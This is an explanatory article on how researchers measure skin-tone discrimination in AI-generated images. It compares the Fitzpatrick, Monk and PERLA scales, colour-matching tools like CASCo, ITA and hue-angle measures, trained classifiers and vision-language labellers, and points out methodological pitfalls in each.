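# Skin-tone classification as a measure of discrimination in AI-generated images

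## Discrimination in generated images and the scales used for skin colour

An image generator is a model that produces pictures from a written prompt. If the prompt names a kind of person without describing their appearance ("a doctor", "a felon"), the generated face still has a skin colour. Researchers and journalists look for discrimination in these unspecified details by running an audit. They generate many images per prompt, use software called a skin-tone classifier to sort every face by how light or dark the skin appears, and compare the counts.

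Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) was an early study of skin colour in AI-generated images. It used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 300 images for each of 14 jobs and three words connected with crime, 5,100 in all. It averaged the skin colour of each face and matched the result to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification from dermatology. Types 1 to 3 counted as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker. Lighter skin dominated the images for every high-paying job. For "inmate", more than 80% of the faces had darker skin, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population.

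In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) made a similar comparison with Stable Diffusion XL, a later model, using 40 prompts and the ten-tone Monk scale, which runs from light to dark. "A doctor" had a tone of 5, "a felon" 8, and "a convict" and "a deportee" 9. Each value describes a single composite portrait, made by aligning all the usable faces for a prompt and taking the median of every pixel. This method discards the variation among the faces, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that quite different sets of faces can yield similar composites.

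The two audits disagree in places. Bloomberg classified 68% of its "social worker" images as darker-skinned, but in the composites the social worker scores 5, the same as the doctor and among the lightest of the 40 portraits. The audits used different models, different skin-colour scales and different methods of reducing hundreds of faces to one number. The published figures are not enough to determine which of these differences caused the disagreement.

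### Why audits count skin tone

People treat each other differently because of skin tone, even within the same race, which sociologists call colorism. *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, by Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, cites research in which darker-skinned adolescents and adults complete less schooling than lighter-skinned ones. Employers also hire darker-skinned people less often and pay them less, and they are more likely to be suspended or imprisoned.

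A count by race can miss differences in skin tone among faces placed in the same racial category. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had three generators depict people by occupation, place and surname, then had an AI model sort the faces by apparent race. Among the faces sorted as Black, average lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white) was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. The researchers also tested for colorism by checking whether Flux Schnell's Black faces got lighter as the pay of the occupation rose, and found no statistically significant trend.

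A generated face has no ancestry and cannot say how it identifies, so raters can judge only its apparent race. When two members of Mucher's team sorted 300 of the images this way, their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the Hispanic category, kappa was only 0.463, and no fact about the faces could settle who was right. Skin colour, unlike race, is recorded in the pixels.

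Measuring skin tone from pixels also costs little, because software can process thousands of faces without paid annotators. Audits need thousands because a generator produces a different image each time. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023), which concerns photographs of real people, adds a legal reason. Image collections often lack data on race and ethnicity because privacy law protects it, so researchers use skin tone instead. They now do the same with generated images. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by classifying the people in the images and comparing the share in each category.

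Race is a social classification that draws on much more than skin tone. In a set of standardised portraits, Khan and colleagues found that skin lightness spanned about 35 points on a 100-point scale among people who identify as Black, about 20 among Asian and Latino people, and about 10 among White people. These ranges overlap. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity*, a study of 789 adults, likewise found that one cannot infer a person's pigment from the race categories that US health agencies use. Drawing a conclusion about race from a figure such as "60% darker-skinned" therefore requires a further assumption.

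That assumption concerns validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Reliability is a separate property, which is whether repeating the measurement under other conditions or with other raters gives the same result. A classifier that labels a face Monk 4 in both warm and cool light is reliable in that respect, but it might still label every face one tone too light. Even if it labelled every tone correctly, counting the tones might not measure discrimination.

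### What counts as a discriminatory depiction

The concern with generated images is what researchers call representational harm, where depictions erase a group or demean it, rather than the refusal of a job or a loan. Images are discriminatory here if the generator under-represents a group, stereotypes it, or renders its members with lower quality or less variety than other people.

Under-representation is plainest when the prompt doesn't describe the person. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, four prompts such as "a person" and "someone", and collected 3,200 images. Face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the people as White, and none of those in the 1,600 Gemini images as Black. Nearly 90% of the GPT faces fell into the two palest Fitzpatrick types. Zero in 1,600 seems too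 low for almost any population, although the right share is debatable and Mucher and colleagues explicitly decline to specify one.

The doctor and the felon are examples of stereotyped association, which is measured by comparing prompts with each other and so does not require a correct share for either one. Ding and colleagues sorted their 40 prompts into white-collar, blue-collar, marginalised, criminal and benevolent identities, and group membership accounted for 59% of the variance in Monk value. That percentage is rough, because there were only 40 portraits and some groups had five or six, but the direction is clear enough.

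Simple counts of light and dark faces are worst at detecting uniform rendering, in which a model gives everyone in a group similar skin. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma*, prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion for people with 93 stigmatised identities, from psoriasis to injection drug use, with 50 images per prompt. The newest version, Stable Diffusion XL, made skin 13.53% darker on average than its predecessors did, but with about 30% less variety in skin tone. Skin tones were most uniform for racial and ethnic identities, as though everyone in an ethnic group had the same skin colour. Because earlier versions defaulted to light skin, an auditor counting light and dark faces might record the darker skin as progress and miss the loss of variety. Wilson and colleagues grant that the darker skin is partly an improvement.

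Mucher's team found something similar in the faces themselves. On a software measure of how alike two faces are, the darkest-skinned people from Imagen 4 Fast averaged 0.405, against 0.183 for people of medium tone. Only 40 images showed skin that dark, so the figure is uncertain, though their scarcity is also a finding. Wan and colleagues' 2024 catalogue of bias definitions lists default depictions, occupations, and characteristics such as "poor" or "pleasant" under skin tone, but it lists image quality only under gender.

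### The Fitzpatrick scale

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to set the first dose of ultraviolet light for psoriasis patients who were taking a light-sensitising drug. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the scale was a questionnaire for "persons with white skin" about how they reacted to the sun, and it did not take skin colour into account. Types I to IV ranged from skin that burns easily and barely tans to skin that barely burns and tans easily.

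The scale's first four types date from the version for white patients; type V, for brown skin, and type VI, for the darkest, came later. According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, types I to IV are based on how skin responds to ultraviolet light, while types V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Even in the clinic, the scale works less well for people with darker skin. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, attribute this partly to differences in self-perception around the world.

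Fitzpatrick types depend on how skin tans, which an auditor cannot determine from a generated face, so audits that report them are judging colour instead. Vemury, who directs a biometrics centre in the US government, has argued in a slide presentation that six-point ratings of photographs should not be called Fitzpatrick ratings. The scale also has no standard set of reference colours, and published versions differ widely, which is why Khan and colleagues left it out of their comparison of scales. Two auditors who rate the same face on the Fitzpatrick scale may therefore be comparing it with different swatches.

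### The Monk scale and the question of inclusiveness

Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, created his ten-tone scale in partnership with Google, according to EE World Online's *How do you accurately measure skin color?*. The scale appeared in 2022 and was meant to cover darker skin more finely. It consists only of colours, so applying it to a picture is at least the kind of use its makers had in mind. Monk notes that Google and Meta have adopted it for their AI systems.

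The main evidence for the Monk scale is a survey reported in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024). Heldreth, working with Monk and Eyee, asked 2,214 people in the United States to compare the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale and the 40-shade palette of Rihanna's make-up brand, Fenty Beauty. People found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, and the difference was greatest among people with darker skin, people of colour and women. The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference between Monk's ten tones and Fenty's forty in how well people felt represented, which is a good argument for using the ten-tone scale.

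This argument is about perception, however, and one of its authors designed the scale that came out best. A classifier can keep assigning people to the wrong category even when they feel that the scale includes them. Mucher and colleagues tried sampling the Monk colours but found them hard to tell apart because the differences were small, so they dropped categories and kept the continuous measurement.

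*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) compares the Monk scale with a colorimetric scale by asking raters which better matched their own skin. On a grey background, every racial group preferred the colorimetric scale, Black raters most strongly. On a white background, Asian, Hispanic and White raters preferred Monk, while Black raters still preferred the colorimetric scale. Since the background colour changed the preference of most groups, the result suggests that matching skin to a swatch is less precise than a printed label makes it seem.

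### The PERLA palette

PERLA stands for the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, a programme of social surveys. Its palette has eleven colours, which the researchers took from photographs on the internet. They did not fully explain in the project's documentation how they chose the colours, but they tried to include variation in undertone, such as pinkness or yellowness, whereas many scales only run from light to dark.

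Scores from different studies can't be compared without checking which way the palette is numbered. Khan and colleagues number it from 1 for the lightest colour to 11 for the darkest, while Balestri gives lighter colours higher numbers. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image 1.5 averaged 8.90 for "a person", which means very pale skin but would mean dark skin under Khan and colleagues' numbering.

### CIELAB, and how well the scales cover the range

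Most of this research compares palettes using CIELAB, which describes any visible colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The International Commission on Illumination designed the system to follow human vision, so that equal distances between colours correspond to roughly equal visible differences. In the red, green and blue values of an image file, two pairs of colours can be equally far apart even though one pair looks much more alike than the other.

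For skin, L* measures most of what people mean by light and dark, and a* and b* measure the undertone. Researchers also compute single skin-tone numbers from these coordinates, such as the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin.

Khan and colleagues used L* to inspect three rating scales: PERLA; the Massey-Martin scale, ten pictures of hands used in American social surveys since 2003; and a chart of 66 colours that L'Oréal scientists built from colour science. They measured the lightness of the digital swatches in Photoshop to check whether each step down a scale got darker and whether the steps were the same size.

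The L'Oréal chart is fairly evenly spaced, with every step between 5 and 8 points of lightness (L*). PERLA covers a wide range, from an L* of 88 down to 16, but the drop from its fifth colour to its sixth is 15 points, about twice the 7 points that ten even steps would give. Its colours also don't always get darker, since the third is slightly lighter than the second, and the tenth and eleventh are equally light. Massey-Martin has a 16-point gap between its first two hands and no difference between the eighth and ninth.

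Equal differences between PERLA labels can represent unequal differences in skin tone, which an audit ignores if it averages the label numbers. If a classifier matches faces to PERLA by lightness alone, two faces on either side of the midpoint of that 15-point gap can get different labels even if they differ by a single point, which hardly anyone would notice, while two faces on the same side can differ by seven points and get the same label. Lightness also gives no basis for choosing between the last two colours at the dark end.

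Uneven steps can also hide a real difference. Khan's team asked whether Black raters see more variation among photographs of Black people than other raters do, and randomly assigned 459 raters to label the same photographs with either PERLA or Massey-Martin. With PERLA, Black raters saw significantly more variation than every other group did. With Massey-Martin, only the comparison with Asian raters showed a clear difference, and only after the team had converted the labels to L*. A study using only Massey-Martin could easily have missed the difference. The researchers did not measure the spacing of the Monk scale's ten tones, so it is unclear whether that scale would do better.

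In the same study, the average of many human ratings of 120 portraits on the L'Oréal chart correlated at 0.97 with the lightness measured in Photoshop. But the raters exaggerated the differences between people. A ten-point difference in the average ratings corresponded to about six points in the measurement, with Black people's skin rated darker than it measured and most other people's rated lighter. Khan and colleagues suggest that other features that signal race may have influenced the raters. Either method works for an audit that only ranks faces from light to dark, but people and software will give different totals if the audit counts how many faces fall past a cut-off.

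### From a face to a finding

All of the skin-tone audits above pass through roughly the same operations, and an error in one carries into the next.

1. Find the skin. Software locates the face and excludes what is not skin, such as eyes, lips and eyebrows. Some audits use only the face and others use all visible skin.
2. Reduce the skin to one colour. Bloomberg took an average and Ding and colleagues a median. Balestri grouped similar pixels and combined the largest groups, to keep glare and deep shadow from pulling the result.
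3. Assign a label, usually that of the nearest swatch in CIELAB. Mucher and colleagues skip this and keep the L* value. Trained classifiers and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, can go from picture to label without showing any colour in between.
4. Aggregate the labels into a share of darker faces or a mean tone. *GLEaN* reverses the order: it merges the faces first and labels the composite once.
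5. Draw a conclusion by setting the result beside another prompt, another generator or a population. Bloomberg found darker skin in 70% of its "fast-food worker" images and compared this with labour statistics in which 70% of fast-food workers are White. The reporters warned in the same passage that skin tone does not equate to race.

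## From pixels to a label by colour matching

Bloomberg and Balestri labelled generated faces by colour matching, in which software measures the colour of the skin and picks the closest swatch on a scale. CASCo, a free program that matches faces to the PERLA palette, is a good example because its developers publish its settings and a worked result. Rejón Piña and Ma (2023), in *Classification Algorithm for Skin Color (CASCo)*, introduced it to social scientists as an objective alternative to having people judge skin colour.

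### Finding the face and the skin

CASCo shrinks each image to a width of 250 pixels, then looks for faces and marks each with a rectangle. According to its documentation, PyPI's *An easy-to-use library for skin tone classification*, it ignores faces smaller than 90 by 90 pixels. It probably applies this limit after shrinking the image, in which case a face must fill at least 36% of the image's width. Most portraits meet this requirement, but a generator asked for "a farmer" may well draw a small figure in a large field. If prompts for some occupations produce more wide shots, the audit loses more of their images.

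The program then estimates how much of the rectangle is skin and discards the rectangle if the estimate is below 15%. The developers added this check because earlier versions had mistaken shirts, collars and necks for faces, and they admit it is still not perfect. The threshold is lenient, since a rectangle can pass when 85% of it is not skin.

When CASCo finds no face, it writes "NA" in the column for the face's number, but it may still assign the image a skin tone. Its developers describe it as detecting a "face or skin area", and it stores annotated pictures even for images with zero faces, so it appears to fall back on whatever looks like skin. An auditor who keeps these rows may be counting the colour of a hand or a sandy background. If an image has several faces, each gets its own row, so a generator that often produces crowds contributes more labels per image. Balestri avoids this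 by measuring only the largest face.

Programs also differ in how they decide which pixels are skin. Rejón (2025) compares CASCo with human coders in *Automated transcoloration* and explains that the program maps the face in HSV, a colour space that separates hue from brightness. Balestri's software uses the shape of the face instead. It places 468 points on the face, outlines the area they cover, cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extends the outline upwards to include the forehead. Selecting pixels by colour can discard skin under unusual light, while selecting them by shape keeps that skin but may also include a strand of hair or a glasses frame.

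### Reducing the skin to one colour

Shadow and glare distort a simple average of the skin's colours, so many programs first sort the pixels into groups with an algorithm called k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm starts with *k* provisional colours. It assigns every pixel to the nearest colour, replaces each colour with the average of the pixels assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

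CASCo makes two groups by default and uses both. Balestri makes four, then takes the largest groups in order until they cover at least 36% of the skin, and averages those. One group can be enough, so almost two thirds of the skin may have no influence on the result. Thong and colleagues make five groups and keep the three lightest, to exclude beards and shaded areas. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025), a study of basketball referees, also makes five groups from each photograph but drops only the black one.

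These rules are all defensible, but they give different colours. Keeping the lightest groups gives every face a colour lighter than its average, and the difference is larger for a face with strong shadows than for one in flat light. Two audits that use different rules can therefore report different average tones for identical images.

### Choosing the nearest swatch

In the CASCo documentation's example, the two groups have the colours #C99676, covering 67% of the skin, and #805341, covering 33%. These codes give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, so the first is (201, 150, 118) and the second is (128, 83, 65). CASCo assigns the face to #9D7A54, the sixth of the eleven PERLA colours, and reports an "accuracy" of 86.27.

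The documentation gives no formula for this choice, but its figures fit the following one closely. For each swatch *s*, the program measures the distance from each of the face's colours *c* and weights it by that colour's share *p*:

D(s) = p₁ × ΔE(c₁, s) + p₂ × ΔE(c₂, s)

Here ΔE is CIEDE2000, a refinement of ordinary distance in CIELAB that better matches the differences people see. The tool picks the swatch with the smallest D. For #9D7A54, D is 13.7, and subtracting that from 100 gives 86.3, which is consistent with the reported accuracy. An older version of the documentation on PyPI uses a different example face and prints a "distance" of 17.37 instead of an accuracy. The formula gives 17.4 for that face.

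"Accuracy" is a misleading name for this number, which measures how close the face's colours are to the chosen swatch, not whether the label is right. The next lighter swatch, #BEA07E, has a D of 14.3, so it would have received an accuracy of 85.7. A user who sees only 86.27 cannot tell that the program nearly chose a different label.

The darker third of the skin determined the label. The lighter colour, which covers the other 67%, is much closer to #BEA07E (a distance of 7.2) than to #9D7A54 (12.3). The darker colour is far from both, but it is closer to #9D7A54 (16.5) than to #BEA07E (28.7), which makes #9D7A54 the nearer match overall by a small margin. If the lighter colour had covered 71% of the skin, the label would have been #BEA07E. So if part of the darker third is shadow, the label may be a result of the lighting. Under Balestri's 36% rule, applied to the same two groups, only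 the lighter colour would count and the label would be #BEA07E.

Plain distance between red, green and blue values is a cruder measure, but it makes the effect of brightness easy to calculate. The weighted average of the two colours is about (177, 128, 101). Its distance from #9D7A54, which is (157, 122, 84), is

√((177 − 157)² + (128 − 122)² + (101 − 84)²) ≈ 27

and its distance from #BEA07E is about 43, so the darker swatch wins comfortably. If the image is 10% brighter, all three values rise by a tenth, the distances become 50 and 25, and the lighter swatch wins. Brightening the image by about 4% is enough to reverse the choice, although nothing about the person has changed.

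These two swatches are 14 points of lightness (L*) apart, one of the wide gaps in PERLA. A palette with smaller gaps gives closer matches, but its labels change more often. A newer copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists two more palettes that users can select, including one from PRODER, a Mexican survey project on discrimination. PRODER's eleven colours cover a narrower range than PERLA's. The example face is only 9 from its nearest PRODER swatch, the sixth from the dark end, and brightening the face by 10% moves it to the eighth. The same change moves the label by only one swatch on PERLA, so a difference of "one tone" between two groups means little without the name of the palette.

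The choice of distance formula can also change the label when two swatches match a face's colour almost equally well. Balestri describes his matching as ordinary distance in CIELAB in one passage and as CIEDE2000 in another. The two formulas probably give the same label for most faces, but anyone repeating the audit would have to guess which one to use.

### The individual typology angle

The individual typology angle (ITA) needs no swatches. It combines lightness L* with the blue-yellow value b*:

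ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

On a graph with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, the ITA is the angle of the line from the point (0, 50) to the skin's colour. The final factor converts the angle to degrees. Skin with an L* of 50 has an ITA of zero, lighter skin has a positive ITA and darker skin has a negative one.

Researchers then divide the angles into categories. Kinyanjui and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, started from five categories and split some of them further. With the usual limits, the five are:

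| ITA | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light |
| Above 41°, up to 55° | Light |
| Above 28°, up to 41° | Intermediate |
| Above 10°, up to 28° | Tan |
| 10° or below | Dark |

The average colour in the CASCo example has an L* of 57.8 and a b* of 22.1. Subtracting 50 from L* gives 7.8, and dividing that by b* gives 0.353. The arctangent of 0.353 is about 19°, so the skin counts as tan.

These five categories separate light skin much more finely than dark skin. The six darkest PERLA colours all have an ITA below 10°, so more than half of that palette falls into "dark". A generator could give everyone below that limit the same skin tone, and an audit using this scheme would not detect it. Some researchers add a sixth category, "brown", between tan and dark. This distinguishes more of the darker tones, but a face classified as dark in one paper can then be brown in another.

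ITA also mixes lightness with yellowness. Two faces with an L* of 65 are equally light, but a b* of 15 gives an angle of 45°, which is "light", while a b* of 20 gives 37°, which is "intermediate". Below an L* of 50 the effect reverses, and the yellower face gets the higher ITA. The measure does not use the green-red value a*. Thong and colleagues point out that its inventors developed it to measure tanning in white people and acknowledged that other populations would require a*.

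### What lightness alone hides

Thong's team keeps lightness and undertone apart. They use L* for skin tone and a second number, the hue angle, for how red or yellow the skin is:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

For skin, the hue angle lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). They call a face light if its L* is above 60 and yellow if its hue angle is above 55°. The CASCo example has an a* of 15.5, which gives it a hue angle of almost exactly 55°. The following table shows what happens to each measure when the average colour becomes 10% brighter.

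| Measure | Original | 10% brighter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest PERLA colour, by red, green and blue | #9D7A54 | #BEA07E |
| Lightness, L* | 57.8 (dark) | 63.1 (light) |
| ITA | 19° (tan) | 29° (intermediate) |
| Hue angle | 55° | 55° |

All three measures of light and dark put the brighter face in a different category, while the hue angle stays the same. Thong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured pictures of a face that software had relit from different directions. L* moved by up to 6 points, but the hue angle hardly changed. Coloured light and make-up do change the hue angle, because they alter the balance of red and yellow.

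With the second number, researchers can find gaps that a count of light and dark faces would miss. Thong's team measured 70,000 photographs from FFHQ, a collection that developers use to train face generators. About 34% of the faces had dark skin, but 86% of those were on the red side, so faces with dark, yellowish skin made up less than 5% of the collection.

The researchers also measured 10,000 images from each of two existing generators, StyleGAN3 and P2, trained on these photographs. P2 produced slightly more dark faces than the photographs contained (34.7% against 33.7%) but fewer yellowish ones (16.6% against 18.1%). Both differences are small, but an auditor who measured only lightness would conclude that P2 had made the faces slightly more varied, and would miss that it had worsened an imbalance in hue already present in the photographs.

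Hue matters most for groups whose skin is similarly light. In a set of studio portraits, Thong and colleagues could distinguish most Black and White people by L* alone. The Asian, Latino and White people overlapped in lightness, but most of the Asian faces were on the yellow side in hue, while the other two groups varied more. A collection containing only Black and White people would cover nearly the whole range from light to dark, so a generator could pass a test of skin-tone variety while almost never depicting an Asian person.

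Undertone also affected the results of other software. When choosing between two faces, Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured light skin over dark with a probability of about 61%, and red skin over yellow with a probability of about 58%. FaceNet, a program that checks whether two photographs show the same person, was half a percentage point more accurate for light faces than for dark ones, but more than a point more accurate for red faces than for yellow ones. The test used only 1,000 pairs of photographs, so these gaps are uncertain.

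The effect was larger when the researchers altered the skin colour in 30,000 portraits and asked Microsoft's face-analysis service whether each person was smiling. For people who were not smiling, the service was right 81% of the time before the change. This fell to 76% when the skin was made lighter and to 70% when it was made redder, so hue mattered more than tone, at least for this task. The researchers made the changes with an image generator, which can disturb other details such as the gaze. To limit this problem, they compared the altered portraits with unaltered ones that had passed through the same generator.

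### When procedures disagree

One argument for measuring skin tone with software is consistency. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) notes that two automated runs on the same image would always agree, while two ratings by people may not. This holds only if both runs use the same procedure. Two runs that both use ITA may still differ, because ITA is a formula and doesn't specify which pixels to use.

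The clearest test of how much this matters comes from medicine. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared four published ITA procedures on a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Earlier researchers had used these procedures to find out whether cancer-detection software works equally well on light and dark skin. The procedures differ in how they find healthy skin and reduce it to one value:

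- A neural network outlines the healthy skin, and the program takes the median L* and b* after removing outliers.
- Fixed colour rules select the skin, and the program averages its red, green and blue values.
- The program measures eight small patches near the edges of the picture and keeps the lightest, on the assumption that the lesion is in the middle.
- The program first corrects the colours as though the average of every picture should be grey, then separates the lesion from the skin by brightness.

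Kalb and colleagues applied the same category limits to all four methods and got clearly different distributions of skin tone. The neural network and the patch method hardly agreed about dark skin. The neural network placed most of the images from the patch method's darkest category, out of six, in the second lightest. The patch method placed every image from the neural network's two darkest categories in the lightest.

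Much of this disagreement came from one line of code. The patch method calculated the angle with the ordinary arctangent, which works only if b* is positive. Under bluish light, pale skin can have a slightly negative b*. With an L* of 70 and a b* of −2, the formula divides 20 by −2 and returns −84°, which is as dark as the scale allows. The arctan2 function uses the signs of both numbers and returns 96°, which is very light. When Kalb's team switched to arctan2, about 21.6% of the images moved from a darker category to the lightest one. Auditors of generated images could easily repeat the mistake, since skin in a portrait with cold, cinematic light may also have a negative b*.

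After the correction, the patch method and the neural network both classified about 99% of the images as showing fairly light skin. Both also classified the same eight images as showing dark skin. A dermatologist who looked at these eight thought the patients probably had light or medium skin and that the pictures themselves were dark. The collection, which came from Austria and Australia, may therefore contain no dark-skinned patients, even though researchers had been using it to compare results for light and dark skin.

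The choice of procedure also affected whether a classifier appeared biased against dark skin or light skin. Kalb and colleagues trained one lesion classifier and kept its predictions fixed, changing only the skin-tone labels. With labels from the neural network, the classifier became less accurate as skin got darker across the first four categories. With the original patch method, it was worst at both ends of the scale. With the corrected patch method, it was worst for the lightest skin and generally improved as skin got darker.

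The problem also occurs with portraits, even though the software doesn't have to avoid a dark patch in the middle, as it does with lesion photographs. *True to Tone* (2026), a study of how faithfully virtual characters reproduce people's skin, applied four methods of extracting skin colour to standardised studio portraits. The methods could place the same person in different ITA categories, so the researchers chose each label by majority vote. Voting is a sensible way to get one label per face, but it will preserve any error that most of the methods share.

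Researchers need images of skin whose pigment they already know to test which procedure is right, because agreement between procedures can't show this. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (Benčević, Šojo and Galić, 2025) used 10,000 computer-rendered pictures of skin lesions in which the rendering program had set the amount of melanin, the main skin pigment. The researchers gave one method a perfect outline of the healthy skin, so none of its error came from locating the skin. The strength of the correlation between its results and the melanin was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The figure was 0.68 for a k-means method without the outline and 0.62 for picking the lightest patch, even after the researchers had corrected that method's constant errors. Differences in lighting accounted for much of the variation in the results that melanin did not explain.

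Converting these angles into categories made the results look considerably worse. When the researchers sorted the images into the six Fitzpatrick types with commonly used ITA limits, even the best of the three methods averaged only 29% correct per type, against about 17% for guessing. Many errors were between neighbouring types, so the angles still put the images in a roughly sensible order. Benčević and colleagues recommend the outline and k-means methods over the lightest patch, and advise checking any colour measurement against several references. An AI-generated face lacks one such reference, because there is no skin outside the picture to measure.

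## Trained classifiers and vision-language models as labellers

The colour-matching programs follow rules that their developers wrote, whereas a trained classifier learns its rules from faces that people have already labelled. A vision-language model, trained on images and text of all kinds, needs only a question such as "What is the skin tone of this person?" Both can in principle allow for dim or coloured lighting, which a swatch comparison cannot. But neither shows how it arrived at a label, so an auditor has to judge it by its results on labelled faces.

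### How a classifier learns

A neural network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each skin tone from an image of a face. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with a person's label for the face. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled tone. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and training repeats these steps for thousands of faces.

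Plain cross-entropy penalizes all wrong tones equally, so calling a pale face dark counts as no worse than calling it light. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) trained a network on six tones from "dark" to "pale" and changed the measure to penalize larger mistakes more. The new measure multiplies the probability of each tone by e^d, where d is the tone's distance in steps from the correct label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and then takes the cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct tone a probability of 0.8 and one other tone 0.2, plain cross-entropy is 0.22 wherever the other tone lies. The weighted error is 0.52 if the other tone is next to the correct one and 1.8 if it is three steps away.

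Whatever the formula, the network learns to reproduce the labels, including the habits of the people who supplied them, who often disagree with each other. Developers therefore test it on images they kept out of training. *Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild* (Matias, Costa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that this is easy to get wrong, using 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One annotator gave each person a Monk tone, which then applied to every photograph of that person.

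When the researchers divided the photographs at random between training and testing, many people appeared in both sets. The neural network DenseNet121 gave the exact tone for 80% of the test photographs, averaged over the ten tones, and a simpler program using colour statistics reached 89%. For people absent from the training set, these figures fell to 36% and 17%. The programs had partly learned to recognise individuals and reproduce their labels. Very high accuracy on a fine-grained scale is therefore a reason to check how the developers divided their images.

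### Classifiers that use more than skin colour

In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues at TikTok (2025) built a skin-tone classifier for auditing image generators. They objected to colour matching partly because the Monk swatches are unevenly spaced in red, green and blue values. Tones 5 and 6 take up most of that colour space, and matching to the nearest swatch labelled most of the faces in their example as tone 6.

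The classifier combines skin colour with facial topology, meaning the shape and structure of the face. To capture facial topology, its developers used the image generator RealisticVision v5.1 to produce 2,000 training faces, under varied lighting, for each of six groups of geographic origin, such as European, African and South Asian. They trained a network to tell the groups apart, then used its internal numerical description of each face instead of its predictions. The colour part consists of the 15 main skin colours and the area each one covers. A final network learns to predict the labelled skin tone from both parts.

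Jin and colleagues tested the INFELM classifier on two image collections. The public one has three classes (white, brown and black), and only an exact match counted as correct on its 292 test images. The other is an in-house set of about 11,000 synthetic images with Monk labels. They used 2,337 of these for testing and also counted a label one step off as correct. Precision, the share of faces given a label that belong there, was 87% on the public set and 90% on the synthetic one. They also ran the method from HEIM, an existing test suite for image generators, which matches the average skin colour to the nearest Monk swatch. Its precision was 71% on the public set and 36% on the synthetic one. On the synthetic images, the root-mean-square error works out at 0.9 of a Monk tone for INFELM and 3.2 tones for HEIM.

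The comparison somewhat favours INFELM, because its classifier was trained on thousands of images from the same collection and HEIM's rule was not. Jin and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for each tone, so the classifier could be much worse on dark skin than on light skin, or the reverse.

A more basic problem is that the facial features come from a network trained to separate groups based largely on US race categories. If most faces with a certain structure have dark labels in the training set, the classifier may learn to label a lighter-skinned face with that structure too dark. This might raise its average accuracy, but it would hide some of the variation in skin tone among people of the same apparent race, which an audit for colorism needs to measure. The researchers did not test for this.

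SkinToneNet, the classifier Matias and colleagues recommend, may use facial structure even though they didn't intend it to. It processes the whole picture because networks restricted to the skin performed worse. Maps of the areas that most influenced its labels mainly highlight skin, but for some light-skinned people they highlight hair. The researchers combined seven existing image collections but relied on just one, CASIA Face Africa, for tones 7 to 10. Because the network processes the whole picture, it could also learn to associate dark tones with that collection's cameras or backgrounds.

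SkinToneNet gave the exact tone for 43% of photographs of people it had not trained on, and came within one step for 87%. CASCo, the colour-matching program, scored 12% and 28% on the same collection, about the same as random guessing. A second colour-based program, which the researchers trained, assigned tones 2 and 7, the most common in the collection, too often.

Colour matching performed poorly on this test, but it was not built for the task. Each person has one label for all their photographs, so a picture taken in deep shade keeps the tone that the annotator judged the person to have, whereas CASCo measures the colour in that one picture. An auditor who wants to know how dark a generated face looks on the screen might reasonably prefer the measured colour.

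### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model converts an image into numbers, processes them together with the words of a question, and generates an answer. Auditors don't need a training set, but their measurement depends partly on how they word the question.

Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, used the vision-language model BLIP-2 to label the gender and skin tone of generated people. For skin tone, they asked it to answer "light", "medium" or "black", with a note that "black" meant dark skin. They then labelled 750 images by hand. BLIP-2's labels matched theirs on 99.9% of the images for gender but on only 63.4% for skin tone.

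BLIP-2 classified only 1 to 2% of the people generated by two standard versions of Stable Diffusion as having medium skin. The generators may almost never have produced medium skin, or BLIP-2 may seldom have used that label. Esposito and colleagues then used BLIP-2's labels both to select balanced images for retraining the generators and to measure how much the retraining had helped. A consistent error by BLIP-2 would have affected both steps without showing up in the result.

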